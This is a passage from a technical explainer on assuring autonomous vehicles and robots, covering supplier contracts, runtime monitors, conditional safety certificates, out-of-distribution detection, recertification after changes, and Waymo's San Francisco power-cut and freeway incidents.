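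A carmaker can also test a sealed camera unit itself, which requires no disclosure from the supplier. Tests in fog and around electric scooters may reveal gaps that the supplier's documents don't mention. But the carmaker can test only the conditions it thinks of, and a good result in fog doesn't show which features of the image the network relied on.

### Who acts when an assumption changes

Suppose the camera firm discovers that its network becomes unreliable above 5 millimetres of rain an hour, not 10. The firm doesn't know which parts of the car rely on the old limit. The controller firm knows how much error its software can tolerate but has no reason to follow the camera's documentation. Only the carmaker has both contracts, so it has to work out the consequences.

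The camera firm must first correct the contract and tell its customers. Šljivo and colleagues recommend that engineers revisit all of a component's contracts after changing one of them. If the engineers only add an assumption, they need to reassess only the contracts about the same type of behaviour, such as timing. The carmaker then checks every guarantee in the car that relied on the camera in rain between 5 and 10 millimetres an hour. It can narrow the ODD, ask the camera firm for a better network, or ask the controller firm to lower the car's speed in such rain. Lowering the speed gives the controller firm a new requirement, so that firm must renew its evidence. Cars already on the road may also need an approved update.

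The interface agreement should therefore name the person at each firm who sends and receives such notices, and set a deadline. An off-the-shelf camera may come without an agreement, in which case the carmaker has to arrange for notices when it buys the part. The carmaker also needs a record of which guarantees depend on which assumptions, because the person who accepted the 10-millimetre limit may have left the company by the time it changes.

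## Checking assumptions during operation

The camera firm's corrected rain limit helps a car on the road only if the car can detect when more than 5 millimetres an hour is falling. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or guarantee still holds. When either fails, the car can no longer rely on its normal guarantees and needs a fallback, which restricts its behaviour or stops it.

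### What a car can observe

The braking car can directly measure its speed, the air temperature, the age of each distance reading and the rain on its windscreen. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues) gives the example of a sensor that should send 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, software with a description of the sensor's normal behaviour can flag a fault.

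A sensor that has lost its calibration but still sends 20 updates a second is harder to catch, because the software has to infer the fault from the data. The car also has to estimate grip indirectly, for instance from rain, temperature and small differences in wheel speed, because only full braking would show the greatest deceleration the road allows.

Some assumptions cannot be checked in time. The car may not see a wet patch around a bend until it is almost there. A contract that assumes rain during at most 10% of operation takes months of driving to check, and a guaranteed failure rate of 0.1% takes thousands of encounters. In these cases, the carmaker has to rely on worst-case values or on evidence gathered before approval.

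### The time from observation to fallback

A monitor protects the car only if observation, decision and fallback together take less time than the danger needs to develop.

Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s when a shower starts. On a wet road it must not exceed 18 m/s, because its detection range is 50 metres. The rain sensor needs one second to register the drops. The monitor then waits for two more seconds of rain, so that spray from a passing lorry doesn't slow the car. Braking gently to 18 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes another second. The car covers 79 metres in these four seconds.

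That is fast enough if the road takes ten seconds to become slippery. It is too slow if the car leaves a tunnel and the road outside is already wet, because for four seconds the car may be unable to stop for a stationary vehicle. A shorter wait would cause more false alarms, and harder braking could surprise the driver behind. The carmaker could slow the car before every tunnel exit, or get reports on road conditions from vehicles ahead. With such reports, the car's guarantee would depend on vehicles whose makers had no contract with the carmaker.

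### Certificates with several prepared guarantees

Researchers in Kaiserslautern developed Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts) for machines that are first connected during operation. An ordinary modular certificate pairs one fixed set of guarantees with one fixed set of conditions. Trapp (2015) argues in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* that this works when an integrator coordinates the parts, but that the guarantees of one machine are unlikely to match the conditions of another developed independently. A ConSert therefore contains several alternative guarantees, ranked from strongest to weakest, each with its own conditions. Safety experts assess all of them before deployment, so during operation the machine only has to check which conditions are true.

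A ConSert has two types of conditions, demands and runtime evidence. Trapp's example is a round baler, a farm machine that rolls hay into bales and can control the tractor pulling it. A demand is a guarantee that another system must give. For instance, a tractor can demand that acceleration commands stay within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value. The demand also specifies an integrity level, the degree of confidence required in the guarantee. Runtime evidence is a check that the machines run themselves, such as whether the function that stops the baler from moving a stationary tractor still works.

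The software evaluates the ConSert when the machines connect, and again whenever the arrangement changes:

1. It checks the conditions that all the guarantees share. Both machines must comply with ISOBUS, the data standard for farm machinery, the baler must pass a self-test, and a further check must show that the two can work together.
2. It takes the strongest guarantee, compares each demand with what the other machine guarantees, and gathers the runtime evidence.
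3. If the conditions hold, it offers this guarantee. Otherwise it moves to the next one down.
4. If no guarantee qualifies, only the default remains. The baler's default has no integrity level, so nobody may use the automation where safety depends on it.

The conditions are simple combinations of AND and OR, which software can evaluate quickly, but some runtime evidence takes more work. If a guarantee relies on two services being independent, each machine lists everything its service depends on, including services from other machines, and the software looks for common entries. This would reveal a position signal that both services use, but not fog that affects both, unless somebody had listed fog as a dependency.

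ConSerts also require a whole industry to agree on names for services and failures, because the software can't otherwise match one machine's guarantee to another's demand.

### Two trucks, a failed sensor and rain

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents ConSerts for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the lead truck, and a computer controls the follower's speed using the lead truck's speed, which is sent by radio.

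The follower's strongest guarantee requires that the radio delay is below 300 milliseconds, that the follower is measuring its own speed properly, and that the leader's reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high. A weaker guarantee allows the reported speed to be up to 4 km/h too high but requires a longer gap. If the conditions for the weaker guarantee aren't met either, the follower may not drive in the platoon.

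The leader can guarantee the 2 km/h limit while it has two working speed measurements, one from the wheels and one from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee only a 4 km/h limit, and the follower drops to its weaker guarantee.

Rain can slow the radio link and reduce grip. The effect on the required gap follows from a formula for safe distance that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017. If the follower does not accelerate while it reacts, the formula becomes

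d = v₁t + v₁²/(2a₁) − v₂²/(2a₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and t is the follower's reaction time. The follower can brake at a₁ or harder, and the leader can brake at no more than a₂.

Suppose both trucks report 20 m/s and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, including the radio delay. On a dry road, the follower brakes at 5 m/s² or more and the leader at 6 m/s² or less. On a wet road, these limits are 3 and 4 m/s². If the follower has no information about grip, it has to assume the worst value for each truck, 3 m/s² for itself and 6 m/s² for the leader. It also has to subtract the possible error from the leader's reported speed.

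| Situation | Possible speed error | Gap if grip is known | Gap if grip is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, both measurements working | 2 km/h | 18 m | 45 m |
| Dry, wheel measurement lost | 4 km/h | 20 m | 47 m |
| Wet, both measurements working | 2 km/h | 29 m | 45 m |
| Wet, wheel measurement lost | 4 km/h | 32 m | 47 m |
| Radio delay of 300 ms or more | Any | No platooning | No platooning |

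In this example, losing the sensor adds two or three metres, while not knowing the grip adds up to 27 metres. Reich and colleagues describe this choice between assuming worst-case values and measuring the actual values during operation. Their safety concept uses worst-case values for braking, so a wet road alone does not change the guarantee. Those values must therefore already cover wet roads, or the platoon could be unsafe in rain even when every condition in the ConSert was true.

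If the radio delay passes 300 milliseconds on a dry road, the follower has to react to the leader using its own sensors, which might take one second instead of half a second. At 20 m/s it then needs 28 metres but has only 18. If it slows down at 1 m/s², nearly two seconds pass before the gap is long enough, and the leader may brake hard during that time. The designers would have to make the platoon disband before the delay reaches the limit, or make it keep the extra distance from the start.

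Reich and colleagues made the follower responsible for the platoon's safety because only the follower can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio link is down. They worked out the ConSerts for this case but report no driving tests.

### What other methods change in operation

In Müller (2019), *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*, dynamic safety contracts combine evidence from a vehicle's own sensors with evidence it receives from others. The result determines what the vehicle may do at that moment, and can be a continuous value, such as the following distance, or one of a few levels. If the software predicts a dangerous situation, it triggers a safe reaction before the situation occurs.

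Müller found that conventional hazard analysis did not suit platoons. It involves working out what happens if, say, a braking signal is missing, but a missing signal causes no collision if the vehicle in front accelerates or changes lanes. Müller therefore derives conditions that the vehicles must maintain, such as a sufficient distance and reliable detection of each other. Each vehicle remains responsible for its own safety. The vehicles must also react fast enough on the actual hardware, so a new computer or radio requires new integration tests.

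Dynamic modular safety cases also rebuild the safety argument during operation. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) describes two factory robots that can share services. To map obstacles, a robot needs a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator. If one robot's distance sensor fails, that robot might use the other's. Software then links the argument modules for the new combination, adds up the failure rates and rejects the combination if a module's assumptions are not met.

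Mirzaei and colleagues count 20 possible configurations, the number of ways to choose three services from six. If a robot needs one service of each of three types and has two of each to choose from, only eight are usable. Even so, the number of configurations grows too quickly for engineers to write every safety case in advance.

The method assumes that the argument for each basic service stays valid after a swap. This is doubtful for learned components, since Miao and colleagues found that the same perception software failed far more often with one steering controller than with the simplest one. A borrowed distance sensor also measures the factory from a different position.

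Fisher and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean that a system checks whether it is still within the limits under which it was certified. The system compares a "self model", which describes its components and their current condition, with a "safety model" of the limits and assumptions from the original certification. This check does not recertify the system, and it is different from American carmakers' declarations that their vehicles comply with the rules.

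Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must send its status to the operator at least once a second. When the antenna is damaged, the drone updates its self model, and a monitor reports that the drone can no longer meet the requirement. The decision software then looks for another way to comply and, if there is none, makes an emergency landing. The monitor can be wrong, because the self model defines a working antenna as one that both sends and receives. If the damaged antenna has lost only reception, the monitor still reports that the drone cannot send. Fisher and colleagues leave it to the decision software to discover that sending still works.

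| Method | What changes in operation | What engineers prepare | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConSerts | The guarantee on offer | All guarantees and their conditions | Worked examples with farm machines and trucks, and projects with industry |
| Dynamic safety contracts | The behaviour a vehicle is allowed | Rules for combining evidence | Platooning and automated parking, with a simulated platoon |
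| Dynamic modular safety cases | The safety argument | Argument modules and templates | A software model of two factory robots |
| Self-certification | The system's record of its own condition | Limits taken from the original certification | A drone example on paper |

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All these methods need someone to name the conditions in advance. Out-of-distribution detection instead looks for inputs that differ from the data a learned component was trained on, whatever the reason.

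Out-of-distribution detection is related to ODD monitoring, which compares measured conditions with the permitted limits, but the two can disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs as an example. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have been trained on too few examples to recognise it. A monitor that checks only place, weather and speed would not detect this problem. Conversely, a car driving at 125 km/h when its limit is 120 is outside its ODD, although its camera images may look ordinary.

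One common type of detector measures how far a new image lies from the training images. The network converts each image into numbers that describe its features, and the detector compares these with the usual range that engineers recorded for the training images. If the engineers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it, the false-alarm rate will be about 1% as long as ordinary driving still resembles those images. Another type compresses and reconstructs each image, on the theory that unfamiliar images come out worse. The simplest type uses the network's confidence score, but this score can be very high even for objects that were not in the training data.

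Test results depend heavily on the data. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 detection algorithms that performed clearly worse when the training labels contained errors. Many could not separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. In another study, a detector identified, with over 90% accuracy, unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones, but it had been given the names of the unfamiliar classes. A carmaker that could name such a class in advance, such as electric scooters, could also have included it in the training data.

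How fast an environment changes affects how the change can be detected. A lighting failure in a warehouse changes a robot's images at once, so a detector can react to a single image. Plant growth changes a farm robot's images so slowly that no single image looks unusual. Comparing a week's images with the training data might reveal the change but would not protect anyone during that week.

### Linking confidence to the causes of accidents

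An out-of-distribution alarm shows that an image is unusual, but not why. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects a network's uncertainty to conditions that safety engineers have identified as causes of accidents.

The analysis starts with a hazard, such as a self-parking car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Each cause in the hazard's fault tree has conditions attached, including rain, fog, light, sun angle and speed. The conditions have numerical ranges; for example, heavy rain starts at 7.7 millimetres an hour, and the densest fog means visibility below 60 metres.

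The method then converts the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for how each depends on others. The Bayesian network also includes the quality of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the model's uncertainty. The method estimates this uncertainty by running the neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

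During operation, the car uses the conditions it observes to calculate how likely the detector is to work. Suppose the tables give the detector a 90% chance of working in rain by day and 70% in rain at dusk. If the car has measured rain and assigns equal probability to day and dusk, the calculated chance is 80%.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA simulator, where a script changed the weather while the car drove. They show the resulting confidence values but do not report how often low confidence coincided with a missed pedestrian or was a false alarm. Experts supply the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine.

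The simulation data also produced more precise ODD limits, but someone has to check them, because two rules in the published example contradict each other. Under the same light and visibility, one rule places all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while the other places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rain is not too heavy. The rules therefore classify a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather as both outside and inside the ODD.

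### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the condition it detects is rare. Suppose a car is outside its ODD for one minute in 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of these minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it detects 95 of the 100 minutes outside the ODD and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms are genuine.

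The share of alarms that are genuine depends on where the car drives. In a region where it is outside its ODD for one minute in 50, the same monitor would raise 1,900 genuine alarms and 980 false ones, so 66% would be genuine.

If errors in successive minutes were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to about 90%, and about 90% of alarms would be genuine. But a low sun that causes one false alarm will probably still be there a minute later. The car would also spend another minute outside its ODD before reacting.

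A genuine alarm does not always mean danger either. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely even when its safety case no longer supports the claim that it will. If the car in the first example stopped at every alarm, it would make more than ten unnecessary stops for each justified one. Slowing down slightly would be much less disruptive, which is a good reason to prepare several levels of guarantee.

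### Monitors that share a component's blind spots

A monitor is most useful when it works in the cases where the component fails. Suppose the camera network fails in 1% of encounters and the monitor misses 5% of those failures. Undetected failures then occur in 0.05% of encounters. If half of the network's failures involve scooters that the monitor cannot recognise either, and it still misses 5% of the rest, the figure rises to about 0.53%, more than ten times as high.

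This is likely when the monitor uses the network's own features. If the network represents a scooter and its rider much like a pedestrian, the detector will also classify them as familiar. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into a network from separate models placed around it. Separate models can provide a more independent check, but they are often specific to one network, so retraining the network may require replacing them too.

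A separate model that uses the same camera can still fail because of the same mud on the lens. Comparing the camera's distance estimate with the radar's would reveal many such errors, although both might miss a vehicle too narrow for the radar's guarantee. The carmaker therefore has to test how well the monitor detects the component's actual failures, not just unfamiliar images in general.

### When stopping is unsafe

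The baler's default guarantee is empty, which is acceptable because the farmer can take over or stop work. A driverless car on a motorway cannot just withdraw its guarantees, because braking from 120 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 17 seconds and 278 metres, and the car has to steer and avoid other vehicles all the way. Its weakest guarantee must therefore include enough perception and control to finish the manoeuvre.

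The fallback also has assumptions. To pull over, the car needs a hard shoulder and working sensors to find it. If heavy rain has disabled the laser sensor, a fallback that relies on it will not work. Müller also warns that a sudden change in behaviour can create a hazard, for example when the car brakes hard unexpectedly and the vehicle behind hits it. The carmaker needs a contract and evidence for each fallback, and a rule for choosing among them. In heavy rain, the car might slow down and leave at the next exit, and stop in its lane only if it can no longer steer safely.

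### Changes nobody anticipated

ConSerts cover variations that engineers have foreseen, even if the engineers don't know which will occur. For machines that must adapt to unforeseen changes, Trapp suggests storing the safety case in the machine, or even letting the machine repeat parts of the hazard analysis. Trapp considers repeating the analysis very complex and advises keeping any module that needs it small.

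Some researchers have tried to generate fallbacks during operation. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS, which uses large pre-trained models to plan fallbacks for mobile robots in unfamiliar situations. It accepts plans that avoid known failure states, so it offers little protection against failures nobody has seen before.

The braking car may never raise an alarm about electric scooters, since they don't violate any ODD limit and may look familiar enough to the network. No single car would then have evidence that an assumption had failed. The first sign might be a rise in near misses across many cars on streets where scooters are common. The carmaker could discover this rise only by combining the cars' records and revising the evidence for the whole fleet.

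## Recertifying after the environment or a module changes

Suppose the fleet records show more near misses on streets where electric scooters are common. The carmaker now knows that something has changed, but most of the claims in its safety case have nothing to do with scooters. Recertification means reassessing part or all of the system after such a change. A modular safety case reduces this work only if engineers can tell which claims the change affects.

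### From a change to a decision

The work has five steps:

1. Describe the change in terms the safety case uses. For example, 8% of the vehicles ahead are now too narrow for the radar's guarantee, where the safety case assumed at most 3%.
2. Trace the assumptions that the change makes false or doubtful, then the guarantees that depend on them, up to the claim about the whole car.
3. Decide which evidence is still valid. The proof about the median program is, but the road tests of the distance estimate included few scooters, so they don't settle the new question.
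4. Replace the evidence that is no longer valid, with new tests, a different contract or a redesigned component.
5. Approve the car for the same conditions as before, restrict it to fewer conditions, or withdraw it.

Cars are usually on the road while this happens, so the carmaker may need a temporary restriction before the fourth step, such as a lower speed on streets with many scooters.

Tracing is the step most likely to go wrong. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites earlier findings that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is expensive and leads to frequent errors. It proposes recording links between requirements, models and evidence throughout design, operation and later changes, so that software can follow them.

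The update process needs evidence too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for autonomous systems. Their template for changes has separate claims that the agreed change is adequate, that the developer implements and deploys it correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. If a camera update passed every test but reached only half the fleet, two versions of the car would be on the road under one safety case.

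### A new camera network and a new bend

Suppose the braking car relies on its camera alone, and the camera firm retrains its network to recognise scooters. The old contract allowed a distance error of up to 5 metres and a processing time of up to 100 milliseconds. The new contract lowers the error limit to 4 metres and leaves the other terms unchanged. It therefore refines the old one, so every guarantee that the carmaker derived from the old contract still follows. The camera firm has to show that the new network meets the new contract, but the carmaker can keep the brake tests and the proof about the controller.

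Now suppose the camera stays the same and a city rebuilds a straight road as a bend with a radius of 100 metres, beside a high wall. The road type, weather and speed limit still match the car's ODD. But a car entering the bend at 20 m/s can see a stationary vehicle only from 30 metres away, and its tyres need some of their grip for cornering. Cornering takes v²/r, or 4 m/s². If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total on a dry road, the amount left for braking is

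√(8² − 4²) ≈ 6.9 m/s²

The car therefore needs about 39 metres to stop, and it hits the vehicle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

| What the safety case relies on | Modules that state or use it | After the camera update | After the road change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance error of at most 5 m | Distance estimate, controller, interactions | Holds, given new camera tests | Needs tests on bends |
| Processing within 100 ms | Distance estimate, controller, shared computer | Holds, given tests on the car's own computer | Holds |
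| Stationary vehicle visible from 50 m | Distance estimate, controller, interactions | Holds | False |
| Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road | Brakes, controller, interactions | Holds | False |
| Proof of the braking logic | Controller | Valid | Valid, but no longer enough to stop in time |

No supplier can fix the second case alone. A better camera cannot see through the wall, and stronger brakes cannot slow the car faster than the tyres' grip allows. The carmaker could limit the car to about 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) as it enters the bend, but the controller would then need advance information about the bend. That adds a map to the safety case, along with the assumption that somebody keeps it up to date.

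The camera update is local only if the contracts cover every interaction it changes. The new network might heat the computer more and slow the other programs, or its errors might stay within 4 metres but last longer. A runtime monitor that uses the old network's internal features may also stop working. The carmaker therefore still has to test the assembled car, but it can concentrate on effects like these.

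*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an interaction that would be hard to find by checking components separately. One component of an autonomous vehicle planned its path. Another braked when the vehicle strayed too far from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A third limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. When the vehicle had to turn sharply into traffic near a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept it from following the path, so it headed for the barrier and the safety system braked. Braking tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could stutter in the middle of an intersection. An analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the shape of the planned paths. An update to only those parameters would seem to affect only the path planner, since every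 component would keep the same inputs and outputs.

### Certification that changes with the evidence

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose making revision a normal part of certification. An approval would list permitted pairs of uses and contexts, and the developer and regulator would revise the list as they learn more. For the braking car, one pair might be following another vehicle at up to 65 km/h on dry, straight roads.

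The developer starts with a model that lists the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the environment it should tolerate. Testing then has three stages. Early-phase testing takes place in the laboratory or on a model, sometimes before anyone has built the system. In transitional testing, engineers put the system into difficult real situations under close control to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system operates in its permitted contexts under heavy monitoring, which the developer gradually reduces. After a surprise at any stage, the developer may return the system to an earlier one.

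The worked example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. In each step, the drone loses its wireless connection with probability p₁ and has to land where it is. It then regains the connection with probability p₂ per step and can take off again. An incident occurs if the landed drone and the robot are in the same place. The drone's designer doesn't control the robot, so the robot moves at random in the model.

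The researchers describe this as a parametric Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices with uncertain outcomes in which some probabilities are unknown parameters. The program Storm calculates the drone's best strategy for different values of p₁ and p₂, and the probability that the drone delivers its package without an incident.

At first the designer does not know the probability of losing the connection or the probability p₂ of regaining it, and assumes that they are equal because both depend on signal strength. The model then gives a success probability of at least about 93%. The assumption is odd, since a strong signal should make losing the connection less likely and regaining it more likely. It also matters for safety, because a grounded drone waits 1/p₂ steps on average, and a longer wait gives the robot more time to run into it. The average wait is about 7 steps if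 p₂ is 0.15 and 20 steps if it is 0.05.

If later tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designer returns to the model and treats them separately. The new analysis might allow the drone to fly only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet this limit, but a city might not because concrete buildings weaken the signal. The designer could then fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. If the drone can land safely on roofs, it can succeed whatever the two probabilities are by crossing between roofs only when it is safe. But it may have to wait on a roof for a long time, so the model would need to include its battery.

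This kind of rule is practical because testers can check it quickly. If the drone loses its connection in 20 of 200 independent steps, they can be 95% confident that p₁ is below 0.15. The 93% figure is an illustration, and a commercial service would need a much higher one.

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their stages to how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, first for limited uses and later for wider ones. They acknowledge that regulators could not copy the procedure directly. A medicine, for example, keeps the same composition after approval, while a car may receive new software every few weeks. The proposal revises permissions for a whole system and has no rule for deciding which module's evidence remains valid after a change, so a carmaker would still need something like the dependency table.

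*Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a research programme on "lifelong" certification that the University of Texas at Austin announced in 2026. The programme's central idea is to repeatedly revise a system's acceptable uses and contexts. Bakirtzis, Ufuk Topcu and their co-authors published this idea in 2022, and Topcu is also part of the new team. The programme adds research on how people's expectations of safety change, how a component can learn while keeping measurable safety margins, and how guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. The researchers plan to work on firefighting aboard ships and on underwater mines.

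The announcement sets out research questions but reports no results. "Dynamic certification is hard," the researcher Fridovich-Keil said in The Daily Texan's *Engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and added that there was a reason nobody had solved it yet.

### How much field data can prove

Driving without failures strengthens a safety claim, but slowly. If serious failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence:

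λ ≈ 3/n

To show that serious failures occur less than once in 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without one. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that California's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. Driving those miles without a failure would support a failure rate of no more than one in about 17,000 miles. California also requires a structured safety case, which has to provide most of the argument about rarer failures.

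If the fleet has its first failure just as it reaches 300 million miles, the highest plausible failure rate rises to about 1.6 per 100 million miles, and the fleet needs another 174 million failure-free miles to restore the claim. Deterioration is also hard to detect. If the true rate doubled from one to two failures per 100 million miles, two failures in the next 100 million miles would not be enough to show it, because two or more would occur by chance about 26% of the time at the old rate.

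Software updates make the problem worse, since miles driven with an old version count only if the update leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled software that could make its cars drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to versions from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Through field monitoring, Waymo discovered that on 22 September a car had slowed for a bus and then proceeded before the bus retracted its stop arm. Years of correct behaviour around school buses before August would not have been evidence about the new versions. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and has to restart its count every 11 weeks never accumulates more than 22 million miles.

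The carmaker can learn faster by counting relevant encounters. If the braking car's fleet passes 3,000 scooters and detects every one, the carmaker can be 95% confident that it misses at most 0.1% of them, provided the encounters are independent. But a scooter that the camera missed may not appear in the records, so someone has to check a sample of the raw images or compare them with another sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues call reasons for doubt "defeaters" and distinguish evidence that a claim is false, such as a collision with a scooter, from reasons to distrust the support for it, such as incomplete records. The carmaker should look for both kinds before it treats a month without reported problems as evidence of safety.

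### Components that keep learning

A component that learns in operation changes without a new release for engineers to test. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) studies swarms that learn at three levels at once. Each drone adjusts its own controller every 10 to 100 milliseconds, the group adjusts its coordination every 1 to 10 seconds, and the overall strategy is adjusted every 10 to 100 seconds. Each level changes the conditions in which the others learn. For example, the coordination software may receive different data because the drones have changed, even though their surroundings have not.

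Bychkov therefore requires contracts to hold throughout learning. One contract limits how far a drone's internal weights may move in a single update. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the drone makes 100 updates between two coordination updates. Its weights can then move by at most 0.1. If the function that turns weights into data for the coordination software at most doubles any difference, the data can shift by at most 0.2. With such limits, Bychkov proves that the total error stays bounded over time. Bychkov also uses a "contract robustness margin", which concerns how much change a contract can absorb, to show when the slowest learning process does not break the contracts of the faster ones.

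A similar margin would help the braking car. If the camera's contract allows an error of 5 metres, tests show errors of up to 3 metres, and each update can add at most 0.05 metres, the contract still holds after 40 updates. The camera firm should renew its tests before then. The 0.05-metre bound is hard to justify. It is easy to limit how far a large network's weights move, but the worst-case effect of that movement on its distance estimates is usually too large to give a useful bound.

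Another of Bychkov's contracts requires a drone's safety response to every dangerous input to stay exactly the same while the rest of the controller learns. This is sensible for known dangers, but someone has to define which inputs are dangerous. The evidence for the approach consists of proofs and numerical examples for swarms of 10 to 100 drones. In those examples, breaking any one of the conditions could let the error grow without limit.

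A developer can instead treat each learned change as an update that needs approval. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) takes this view of robots that improve themselves after sale. It finds that robot-safety standards offer no clear way to recertify these robots, and that there is no agreement on how to audit a change afterwards or who is responsible if the new behaviour injures someone. Changes confined to separate code or small add-on modules are easier to audit than changes spread through a network's weights. For a car, the safest approach at present is probably to collect data on the road, retrain the network elsewhere and release a frozen version after testing, although the car then adapts more slowly.

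### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

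This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, more than 96% of which ended when the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, rather than dark lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections successfully.

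Each car could therefore handle the unusual condition. The assumption that a person would answer promptly failed, because it holds only while few cars ask at once. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, no request waits long, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 30 minutes. No test of a single car would reveal this problem, and neither would a monitor that compared the weather and road with the ODD.

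Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Fleet growth therefore called for reassessment, even though neither the car nor the streets had changed. Waymo's more than 100 million driverless miles were weak evidence that the procedure would work with a larger fleet, because city-wide power cuts are rare and affect hundreds of cars at once.

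City records show how the waiting cars affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A count of collisions would leave out most of the 42 incidents. The city considers its list incomplete because its staff gave priority to the emergency.

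The same event overloaded the hotline, which was part of the fallback. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. These measures address the cause directly, but they also assume that Waymo learns quickly where the power is off and that the cars can still receive this information. Both assumptions might fail in an earthquake. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies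 test in joint exercises. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rule-making. The city has the stronger case, since the number of cars contributed to the problem. In July 2026, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during the Independence Day celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

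### When the replacement evidence is not enough

Waymo followed the steps of recertification more closely when its cars later had trouble on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars mishandled closed construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove past traffic cones into active work lanes on 18 May. The company restricted freeway driving and then recalled 3,871 driving systems. On 16 June it began installing software to detect and avoid construction zones, and it returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

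In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The department said that three cars had entered closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to pass a police car holding back traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Nobody can tell from these incidents whether the first fix reduced the failure rate without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed before and after June. But the incidents show that the evidence for that fix did not cover every way a lane can be closed.

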